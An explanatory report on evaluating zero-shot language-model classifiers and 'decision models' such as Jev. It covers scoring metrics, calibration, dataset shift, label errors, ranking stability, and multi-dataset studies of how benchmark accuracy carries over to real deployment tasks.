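# Zero-shot LLM classifiers: benchmark accuracy and accuracy in real use

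## Zero-shot classifiers and how their accuracy is scored

A zero-shot classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories from a written instruction, without labelled examples of the task. For example, a company that wants to route its support tickets writes down the names of its teams and a line on what each one handles, and the model can start routing the same day. The same method can be used to flag abusive posts or sort survey answers by topic.

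*Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual method of about fifteen years ago, which was to count how often each word occurs in an email, then fit a simple statistical model to emails that people had already marked as spam or not spam. Later neural classifiers such as BERT still needed labelled examples for every new set of categories. People who trained these classifiers could hold back some of their labelled examples to measure how often the classifier was wrong. Zero-shot classifiers need only a written instruction, which saves the work of labelling, but a user without labelled examples has nothing to check the answers against and tends to rely on scores that other people measured on different texts.

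### From instruction to label

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy problems in one such model, uses a support ticket as an example. A customer reports that the app crashes on startup and asks for help the same day. The model's instruction is to choose which of the company's three teams (billing, technical or delivery) should handle the ticket.

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a program then searches the reply for the name of a team. Usually the reply is just "technical". But the model can also write "this looks technical, although billing may owe a refund", and the program then needs a rule for choosing between the two teams. The model can also name a fourth team that does not exist. It gives a confidence only if the instruction asks for one, and that figure is also generated text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's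 Guide to System 1 Models*, calls such stated confidences notoriously unreliable.

A program can skip the written reply and read the model's probabilities directly. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program can therefore list the options as A (billing), B (technical) and C (delivery), and read only the probabilities of those three letters. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) explains this method with working code. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to A, 0.60 to B, 0.01 to C and the rest to tokens that are not options. The program ignores the rest and divides each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.63, which gives 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. It sends the ticket to the technical team because B has the highest probability, 0.95. This takes a single pass through the model, and there is no written reply to parse.

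As Tahir notes, without further training the 0.95 probably reflects how likely the letter B is as the next token, not the chance that "technical" is right. It also depends partly on the wording and order of the options, according to the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), and neither has anything to do with the ticket.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 zero-shot classifiers, including three families of models other than large language models. Entailment models predict whether the ticket implies a sentence such as "this is about a technical fault". Embedding models turn the ticket and each label into lists of numbers and pick the label whose list is closest to the ticket's. Rerankers, which come from search engines, treat the ticket as a query and rank the labels as if they were documents.

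### Jev and the decision models that followed it

In mid-September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, which returns a probability for each listed answer and writes no text. This report calls any such model a decision model. The developer sends a "state" (here, the ticket) with questions and their allowed answers. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. "Choice" picks from a list, "Score" places the text on a rubric, and "Noul" answers a yes-or-no question with one number between 0 and 1. For the crash ticket, Choice returns "technical" with a probability of 0.95, and gives the other two answers 0.03 and 0.02. Only Choice and Score also return a separate confidence value.

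In the founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot send a ticket to a team that is not on the list. It can still send the crash report to billing, and restricting the form of an answer will not prevent that.

How Jev works internally is mostly unknown. TypeSafe says it has a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has published neither the architecture nor the training data, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. Outside users have found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01. They saw no zeros in 2.4 million answers, so a category that fits one text in ten thousand never gets a probability that low. Four of 510 labels changed when researchers sent an identical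 request again.

Competitors arrived within weeks. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty by mid-October. Three come from large companies:

- Clef, from Cloudflare, appeared on 1 October. It has 27 billion parameters, Cloudflare built it on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and anyone may download it. According to Le Fil IA, Cloudflare describes it as fully compatible with Jev's interface.
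- Microsoft-Decision-1 followed on 9 October, when Jaloza (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, presented it as a "decision-scoring model". It too returns a probability for every possible answer. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.1 in November.
- OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, entered public beta on 6 October and general release on 22 October. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found the same three question types as Jev's. Asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0.

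Decision models differ little from ordinary language models. Clef is a language model with extra training, and *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) argues in its title that language models "are already" decision models. TypeSafe sells the format with a promise that the probabilities are calibrated. That promise can be tested only by comparing the probabilities with correct answers.

### What counts as the right answer

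A gold label is the human or expert label that evaluators treat as correct when they score a classifier. Gold labels usually come from people working with a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules. A support ticket about an app that crashes at the payment screen could be labelled "technical" or "billing". If the codebook does not settle which label applies, the labellers often settle it among themselves, and their habit becomes an annotation convention, a rule they follow that the label's name does not state. A model given only the label names has no information about this convention, so it is marked wrong each time it chooses the other label.

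Some published accuracy scores are not measured against human labels. According to *Typed Decision Models*, TypeSafe reports no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models. A high score means that Jev agrees with those models, including where they are wrong.

A benchmark is a fixed, labelled dataset on which researchers score and compare models. BTZSC combines 22 of them, all public and in English, with between 2 and 77 categories each. They include film reviews, news stories in four topics and short messages to a bank. A deployment task is the classification a user needs, on the user's own texts and with the user's own definitions, such as sorting the company's ticket queue. Public datasets also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that the items or their labels may already be in a model's training data. A private queue mostly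 avoids this risk. Aarab left out models whose documentation lists the datasets as training targets, but could not rule out undocumented overlap.

### Scoring 1,000 tickets

A classifier can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ticket needs an answer today. In one example, people have labelled 1,000 tickets, 100 of them as urgent. The classifier finds 80 of the urgent tickets, misses 20, and wrongly marks 45 other tickets as urgent.

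| | Gold label: urgent | Gold label: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: urgent | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier: not urgent | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four common measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| Precision: share of flagged tickets that are urgent | 80 / 125 | 64% |
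| Recall: share of urgent tickets that the classifier flagged | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 71% |

Accuracy is the most commonly reported measure, but it is the least useful one here. Because 900 of the 1,000 tickets are not urgent, a program that never flags anything scores 90%, only 3.5 points below the classifier's 93.5%.

More than a third of the flagged tickets were flagged wrongly, so precision matters to the staff who work through them. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the category. Recall matters to customers because the classifier left twenty people with urgent problems in the ordinary queue, where staff who look only at flagged tickets won't see them.

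F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. It is useful for ranking models, but classifiers with the same F1 can make different errors. Suppose a second classifier finds 64 urgent tickets, misses 36 and raises only 16 false alarms. Its precision is 80% and its recall 64%, the reverse of the first classifier's figures, so its F1 is also 71%. Its accuracy is higher, at 94.8%, but it misses nearly twice as many urgent tickets. Whether having fewer false alarms is worth the extra misses depends on what a missed ticket costs the company, which neither F1 nor accuracy measures.

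Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category. For "not urgent", precision is 855/875 and recall is 855/900, which gives an F1 of 96%. The average of 71% and 96% is about 84%. The same classifier on the same tickets therefore has an F1 of 71% or a macro-F1 of 84%, so readers need to check which one a score labeled only "F1" refers to. Aarab uses macro-F1 as the main measure because it gives every category equal weight, however rare. With 77 categories, this prevents a model from scoring well by handling only the common ones. The drawback is that the score is noisier, because a category with ten items affects the average as much as one with a thousand.

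Chance-corrected agreement is another way to handle the 90% floor. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often the classifier would match the gold labels if it assigned the same number of flags at random. Here it flags 12.5% of tickets and 10% are urgent, so expected agreement is 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.80. Kappa is then (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.68. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0. Researchers also compute kappa between two human labellers for comparison. A kappa of 0.68 is close to human agreement if two trained people reach only 0.70 with each other on these tickets, but poor if they reach 0.95.

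### Thresholds and calibration

The counts in the table depend on the threshold, which is how high a probability must be before a ticket counts as urgent. A Noul answer, or an OpenAI predicate, is a probability, so somebody has to choose that threshold. Suppose the table used 0.5 and the company raises it to 0.8. Fewer tickets are then flagged, perhaps 65 urgent ones and 15 false alarms. Precision rises from 64% to 81%, accuracy from 93.5% to 95%, and F1 by a point, while recall falls from 80% to 65%, all with the same model. A published precision or recall is therefore always a figure for a model at some threshold, which was either chosen to suit somebody else's purposes or just the default.

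A sensible threshold is easier to pick if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the standard example: of the emails that receive a spam probability of 0.7, about 70% should be spam. Good calibration lets a company automate the confident answers and hand the doubtful ones to staff. But Molas points out that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies that send the same email get the same probability back, even if the rest of their mail is very different. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that on public banking messages, Jev's answers with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

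The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose the 1,000 urgency answers, 935 of them right, fall out like this:

| Average confidence in the chosen answer | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
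| 0.99 | 800 | 784 (98%) | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 31 (62%) | 0.13 |

ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.03. It is this low because the 800 easy tickets carry most of the weight. On the 200 harder ones, where the company most needs to know when to trust the classifier, the confidence is 10 to 13 points too high. Many papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It therefore penalises both poor calibration and probabilities too vague to separate urgent tickets from the rest.

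All of these measures need gold labels, which the company with the ticket queue doesn't have. It can look up published scores on film reviews, news stories and bank messages, but even the ranking of models changes with the task. Aarab found that language models did best on topics and rerankers did best on intent and emotion, with no single model ahead on everything. It is therefore unclear how much a user can infer from scores on a few datasets that don't include their own task.

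## Why theory expects scores to change between tasks

An accuracy score is an average over particular texts with particular gold labels. It can change when the texts or the labels change, even if the model and its instruction stay the same. Statisticians treat a labelled dataset as a sample from a joint distribution of texts, x, and true categories, y. A company's ticket queue can differ from a benchmark in several parts of that distribution:

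- Label shift is a change in prevalence, P(y). Urgent tickets become rarer, say, but those that do arrive look like the urgent tickets in the benchmark.
- Covariate shift is a change in the kind of text, P(x). Customers write long emails instead of short messages, but any given text still belongs in the same category.
- Concept shift is a change in what the categories mean, P(y|x), so that the same text now belongs in a different one. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pattern on chest X-rays that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, might label COVID-19.

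The consequences of an error can also differ between users. Even when the texts and labels are identical, a missed ticket may be a nuisance for one company and lose another company a customer.

### Prevalence

The classifier in the urgency example has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (45 of the 900 tickets that were not urgent). Each of these is a rate within one category, so under label shift both stay the same. Precision mixes the two categories and therefore depends on the prevalence p:

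precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

At 10% prevalence, precision is 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.045), or 64%. At a company where only 1% of tickets are urgent, it is 0.0080 / (0.0080 + 0.0495), or about 14%. Out of 10,000 tickets at that company, the classifier flags 575, and only 80 of them are urgent. Accuracy, which is recall × p + (1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − p) where p is prevalence, rises from 93.5% to about 94.9%.

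| | 50% urgent | 10% urgent | 1% urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| F1 for "urgent" | 86% | 71% | 24% |
| Macro-F1 | 87% | 84% | 61% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A benchmark whose builders collected equal numbers of each category corresponds to the left-hand column. A company in the right-hand column that reads only the accuracy figures would expect an improvement, and would then find that six in seven flags are wrong. (A program that never flags anything would score 99% there.)

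The effect is large for real classifiers too. *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* (Pospisil, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on whether tweets from a public dataset were ironic. The model correctly identified 96.5% of the ironic tweets, with an F1 of 0.747 and a Brier score of 0.259. The Brier score equals the error rate when a classifier returns only labels, so these figures imply that about 40% of the tweets were ironic and that the model also flagged about 41% of the sincere ones. Its precision was therefore about 61%. If only 5% of the tweets had been ironic and the model had flagged the same percentages of ironic and sincere tweets, its precision would have been 11%.

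The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is also stable under label shift. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent ticket gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so it does not depend on prevalence. In simulations for *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021), changing the prevalence barely changed the AUC. However, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUC equals an average of accuracies over a range of prevalences, and the model's own scores determine which ones. AUC is therefore of limited use to somebody with one queue. If only 1% of tickets are urgent, a model with a high AUC can still give mostly false alarms.

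A classifier's probabilities stop being well calibrated when prevalence changes. Suppose they are well calibrated in a queue where 10% of tickets are urgent, so 70% of the tickets given a probability of 0.70 are urgent. If prevalence drops to 1%, only 17.5% of the tickets with that same probability are urgent. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual correction, which is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Here 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "urgent" and 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33 for "not urgent", so the corrected probability of "urgent" is 0.07 / 0.40 = 0.175. A company can move its threshold instead, but either way it needs labeled tickets to find out its own prevalence. Pospisil points out that a language model has no information about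 whether the category is rare in the user's data. The user can state the prevalence in the instruction, but it is not clear that the model will use it properly.

All of this holds only if urgent tickets are similar in both places, and often they aren't. If a company has few urgent tickets because its app rarely crashes, the remaining ones may be about billing disputes or lost parcels, and the 80% recall measured mostly on crashes may not apply to them.

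### Kind of text and meaning of the categories

Under covariate shift, any common metric can change, because recall, precision, AUC and calibration are all averages over texts. A classifier might be right on 98% of short messages and 70% of long forwarded email threads. It would score 95% on a benchmark with 90% short messages but 78% in a queue with 30% short messages, although its accuracy on each kind of text is the same. Calibration carries over only if the predicted probability is right for every text, not just on average among texts with similar predictions.

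The user can sometimes work out the new score without new labels. If the benchmark contains both kinds of text, weighting its results by the queue's mix gives the 78%. This fails if the benchmark has no long threads, because there are no long-thread results to weight. In the sepsis study, training hospital models with weights of this kind helped with covariate shift but not with concept shift.

Concept shift is the worst of the three for a user who relies on published scores. Suppose 10% of tickets report a crash at the payment screen, and the benchmark's labellers called these "technical", but the company's rules send them to billing. A classifier that scored 93% on the benchmark, with all of these tickets right, would score 83% at the company with the same answers. Any metric that uses gold labels can change. The company can't detect the problem from unlabelled tickets, because the texts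 and the classifier's answers are the same under either set of rules. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested methods for estimating how common a category is and found that all of them got worse as concept shift grew. Sometimes a method's own bias offset part of the error, which made the method look better than it was.

Unlike a trained classifier, a zero-shot one lets the company address this by writing its rule about payment crashes into the instruction. But somebody first has to notice that the rule is needed. The published score was also measured with the benchmark's instruction, so it describes a different classifier from the one the company gets by rewriting that instruction.

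### What the errors cost

Differences in the cost of errors do not change any metric, but they can change which classifier a company should use. Of the two classifiers with the same F1 in the urgency example, the one with 80% recall has 16 fewer misses but 29 more false alarms. It is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a false alarm.

That figure is for 10% prevalence. At 1%, the same classifier avoids 1.6 misses per 1,000 tickets but raises about 32 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if a miss costs at least about 20 times as much as a false alarm. A company can do this calculation from recall, the false-alarm rate, and its own prevalence and costs. Published results would be far more useful if they always included both rates for each category.

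### Many items do not make up for few tasks

If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 film reviews right, the standard error of that figure is 0.3 percentage points, which makes it a very precise estimate of accuracy on that kind of film review. But for estimating accuracy on support tickets, it is a single observation, because it comes from one task, and it would still be one if the test included another 90,000 film reviews.

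Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems that a program generated by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small language model's score varied from one draw of 100 problems to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. An ordinary 95% confidence interval treats all 100 problems as independent, so it was equally narrow in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

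The classical explanation is the design effect. When a test has m items from each source, and items from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so using 10 items per template multiplies the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The measured increase was larger still because the baseline used 100 different templates from a small pool, which made it unusually stable.

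How much this matters depends on ρ. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random. Neither dataset involves classification, but the same arithmetic applies to labelled texts. A sample from a single source can't show how much scores differ between sources. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from one repository and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories, the intervals never contained the true score.

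Scores can vary widely even between tasks from the same field. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 316 tasks from 31 tabular datasets, such as medical records and social surveys. Each row was turned into text, and the models predicted one column from the others. For GPT-4o-mini, 19% of the variance in AUC was between datasets and 81% was between tasks on the same dataset. Many datasets had some tasks with an AUC above 0.9 and others below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard for any model to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of a model trained on labelled data, the share between datasets rose to 53%. So the model is stronger in some fields than in others, but users care about how many errors it makes, and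 a good result on one column was little guide to that on the next. The problem should be somewhat smaller in text classification, since the answer is usually in the text.

### How uncertain a new task is

Medical statisticians have a formula for almost this situation. A meta-analysis pools k studies of the same treatment, and a doctor wants to know how well the treatment will work in a new place. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argued that the usual result, a confidence interval for the average effect, does not answer that question. They proposed a prediction interval:

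mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. In their example, 14 studies compared how easily people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.53. The prediction interval for a new study was wider, from −0.01 to 0.74, and included zero.

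We can apply this to classifiers by treating each benchmark as a study. For example, a model might have an average accuracy of 80% on 20 benchmarks, with a between-task standard deviation of 12 points. This standard deviation should exclude noise from finite test sets, but with 1,000 items per benchmark that noise is only about 1 point. The squared standard error of the mean is 144 / 20 = 7.2, and t with 18 degrees of freedom is 2.10. The prediction interval therefore extends 2.10 × √(144 + 7.2), or about 26 points, on either side of the average.

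The average score across benchmarks is known to within about 6 points. Using 200 benchmarks would narrow that to 2 points but would barely improve the prediction for a new task, which would still be uncertain by 24 points.

An interval of 80 ± 26 runs from 54% to 106%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The formula assumes that true accuracies are normally distributed, which they are not near 100%. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) found the same problem with clinical prediction models. In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, they recommend computing the interval for AUC on the logit scale, log(a / (1 − a)), then converting it back. Doing the same for accuracy changes the example's interval to roughly 44% to 95%, which includes both accuracies high enough to run a classifier unattended and accuracies too low for any use.

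Looking only at similar benchmarks narrows the range less than a user might expect. If five of the 20 benchmarks are about customer messages and their scores have a standard deviation of only 6 points, the t value with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18, and the interval is still 21 points either way.

### Benchmarks are not a random draw

The interval is valid only if the new task is like a random draw from the same population as the benchmarks. Higgins and colleagues express this condition as exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, one has no reason to expect a higher value for the new case than for the old ones. They also warn against thinking of the studies as a random sample, since researchers design each study in light of earlier ones.

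Benchmark builders do the same. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, covering many abilities besides classification. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About two in five reused data from earlier benchmarks, so 20 benchmarks may amount to fewer than 20 independent observations.

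This selection can shift the centre of the interval as well as its width. Researchers publish datasets on which their labellers agreed reasonably well, and a company's categories may be much vaguer. Contamination also pushes benchmark scores up. But researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy for current models with harder ones, so a plain routing task may well be easier than the average benchmark. Nobody can work out the net effect from theory. The 26 points are best read as the uncertainty that remains under a generous assumption.

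### The ceiling that wrong gold labels set

Wrong gold labels can also make scores too low. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 92%. With two categories, and label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, where e is the share of wrong labels. With e = 8%, true accuracies of 99% and 95% become 91.2% and 87.8%. Both scores look mediocre, and the second classifier seems only slightly worse than the first, although it makes five times as many mistakes.

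Error rates of this size do occur. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models relabel items from four public datasets on whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then rechecked every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

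These corrections favour the language models somewhat. Nobody rechecked the items where models and labellers agreed, so any mistakes they shared still count as correct. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher, and GPT-4's true accuracy may be lower than 0.83.

Wrong labels also spread from older datasets into newer ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used 114 models to search about 21,000 items from preference and multiple-choice benchmarks for those on which stronger models choose the official answer less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label, according to an adjudication by GPT-5.4. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, others had been carried over unchanged from an older dataset, and some items had no single defensible answer.

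A classifier can score above the ceiling set by label errors only by reproducing some of those errors. Land and Bikel found one such model, which agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. They think contamination or tuning towards the benchmark could explain this high agreement.

A classifier can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, while a perfect classifier agrees with each of them on 90%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same effect in simulations with noisy labellers. The labellers reached an F1 of 0.58 with each other, and a simple model trained on their labels reached 0.67 with them. A score above human agreement therefore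 doesn't prove contamination, and a score equal to it doesn't mean that a classifier cannot improve.

Because of the ceiling, a classifier that scores 85% on a benchmark might be much more accurate than that, and it could score higher when users test it against their own careful labels.

### Rankings carry over better than levels

A common reply to this argument about score levels is that users mostly want to pick a model, and that the order of models is more stable than their scores. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. A model's score on a task can be split into the model's general strength, the task's difficulty, and an interaction, which is how well that model suits that task. Predicting the score requires all three, but the task's difficulty cancels out when two models are compared on the same task.

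For example, if one model leads another by an average of 3 points on 20 benchmarks, and the lead has a standard deviation of 4 points, the prediction interval for its lead on a new task is 3 ± 8.6 points. This is far narrower than ± 26. The model has about three chances in four of doing better on the new task, but it could still do 5 points worse.

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on shifted data. The two were strongly correlated for photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, but less so in some cases, including one of tissue samples. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation negative, so that models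 with higher accuracy on data like their training data tend to have lower accuracy on shifted data.

Recent tests of whether language models keep the same ranking across benchmarks have had mixed results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tested language models that judge which of two answers is better, had the most favourable results. Ranked by robustness to the position of the answers, the judges kept much the same order across six benchmarks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.87. An adversarial version of one benchmark lowered their scores but did not change their order. Rankings on measures that depend on the content of the answers carried over only partly.

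Other comparisons found much less agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports correlations from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.34, for 14 open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ranked 23 open-weight models on four tests of common sense and on eight tasks that should need it, such as recognising sarcasm or indirect requests. Revised versions of a benchmark mostly ranked the models in the same order as the original. On the eight tasks, models moved an average of six places from their benchmark ranks, and typically at most about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in a task's top three. Some of this movement is noise, because several tasks had 100 items or fewer. But for one task, drawing implied meanings from a sentence, several of the correlations with the benchmarks were negative.

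Models' familiarity with particular tasks may partly explain why their scores change between tasks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked quite differently on two sets of maths problems, but the rankings agreed much better after the researchers adapted every model to each task. This suggests that a common underlying ability affects performance on both sets. However, people use zero-shot classifiers to avoid that adaptation, so they can take little reassurance from this result.

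Together, the tests support using a ranking to separate strong models from weak ones and draw up a shortlist. They do not support choosing the top model over the runner-up because of a 2-point lead on other people's data, especially because Aarab found that the best type of model differs between topics, intents and emotions.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough. In the study by Ren and colleagues, four models ranked in order of their general strength. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.77, a gap of 0.11, while a single model's AUC could differ by more than 0.4 between two columns of the same table. For the company with 1% urgent tickets, the top-ranked model might well be the one with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 86 of every 100 tickets it flagged would still not be urgent.

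## Tests across many public datasets

Theory predicts that a classifier's accuracy will vary between tasks, but not by how much. Three studies from 2026 measured this variation on public datasets, the largest using 338. They are the best available answer to the complaint that published scores come from a few familiar benchmarks.

### More than a thousand yes-or-no tasks

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, tested nine OpenAI models on 1,141 yes-or-no tasks with up to 200 texts each. A typical task asks whether a newspaper article is about sport, or whether a political speech is against immigration. The researchers began with about 317,000 text datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, and narrowed them down in four steps:

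1. About 3,000 datasets carried a tag saying that people had made or curated the labels.
2. About 2,200 of these had an open licence.
3. A language model judged 372 of them suitable, meaning that they were complete, contained only text, had gold labels for whole documents and were not quizzes.
4. The researchers managed to download and clean 338.

GPT-5 then identified which columns held the texts and the labels. A definition of each category was also generated automatically, and the models had to reproduce the human labels using these definitions.

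| Model | Median accuracy | Middle half of tasks | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 52.5% to 78.0% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 68.0% to 90.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 69.0% to 92.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.5% | 68.9% to 91.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.0% | 70.0% to 93.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 71.4% to 94.5% | 0.82 |

GPT-5's accuracy spans 23 percentage points across the middle half of the tasks. Very little of that spread is noise, because with 200 texts the standard error of one task's accuracy is only about 2.5 points. The spread is also wider than in the prediction interval example above, where a standard deviation of 12 points would give the middle half a range of about 16 points.

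At the tenth percentile of tasks, the best models' accuracy was around 50% or slightly higher. On a yes-or-no task, random guessing averages 50%, and always giving the more common answer gets at least 50%. So on roughly one task in ten, a user would have done about as well without a classifier.

A score of 50% can arise in several ways. Suppose 20 of 200 texts belong to the category, and the classifier flags all 20 plus 100 others. Its accuracy is 50%, but its recall is 100%, and a higher threshold might make it useful. In other cases, the classifier's answers may be unrelated to the labels, or the automatic set-up may have produced a definition that doesn't match what the labellers did. Random mistakes in the gold labels can't explain a score of 50%, because under the formula in the previous section, measured accuracy is 50% only if true accuracy is also 50%. Such mistakes matter more at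 the median, where a measured 85% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 92% if 8% of labels are wrong.

### The case for general accuracy

Asirvatham and colleagues make a good case that GPT is a general measuring tool. Most earlier papers tested one or a few datasets, which made it easy to pick ones where the model did well or badly. The team instead used a fixed procedure to choose datasets and reported the whole distribution of scores. They did not train or adjust any model for the tasks. Accuracy was similar across subject areas, and models that do better on general tests of reasoning also did better at labelling.

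They also point out that people disagree about labels, so agreement with people can't reach 100%. To see how close GPT comes to the practical limit, they took three datasets in which several people had rated each item. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other people's, then correlated GPT's ratings with the average of everyone's. Across 23 variables, GPT-5 matched the consensus better than a typical human rater on 13 and worse on 3, with no clear difference on the other 7. This suggests that a researcher who would accept one trained assistant's labels should find GPT-5's acceptable too.

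In a separate test on 150 items, GPT picked the winning argument in a Reddit discussion 68.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a human labeller. The gap is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two sets of answers are independent, but it illustrates that the model is not always wrong when it disagrees with a person.

Only two of the 23 variables in the comparison with human raters involved reading a text. GPT-5 did better than the typical rater on politeness (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.45) but worse on formality (0.75 against 0.83). The other 21 variables come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. GPT received a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated the freedom of the press from what it knew. This tests historical knowledge, and the experts' ratings are public. The comparison also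 slightly favours GPT, because its ratings are compared with an average that includes one more person and is therefore a little less noisy.

The 1,141 classification tasks include no comparison with individual raters, so it is unclear how close GPT-5's median of 85% is to what trained people would achieve on the same texts.

### What the filter leaves out

All 338 datasets are public, and someone thought each one worth labelling, cleaning and publishing, unlike most companies' ticket queues. The first filter removed 99% of the candidates, mainly because the uploader had not filled in a particular tag, which is probably unrelated to how hard the texts are. The later screening may have favoured easier texts, because a language model decided which datasets had proper gold labels and may have dropped the messier ones.

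The generated definitions could bias the results in either direction. Definitions written by one language model may suit another unusually well. But a user who knows exactly what "urgent" means at their company can write a better definition than a program that infers it from a dataset's description, so some of the worst scores may be due to poor definitions.

The 1,141 tasks are also not fully independent, because each dataset supplied more than three of them on average. Two of the three authors worked at OpenAI during the research, which OpenAI supported, and every model in the table is OpenAI's. This is a reason to consider the recommendations separately from the data, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

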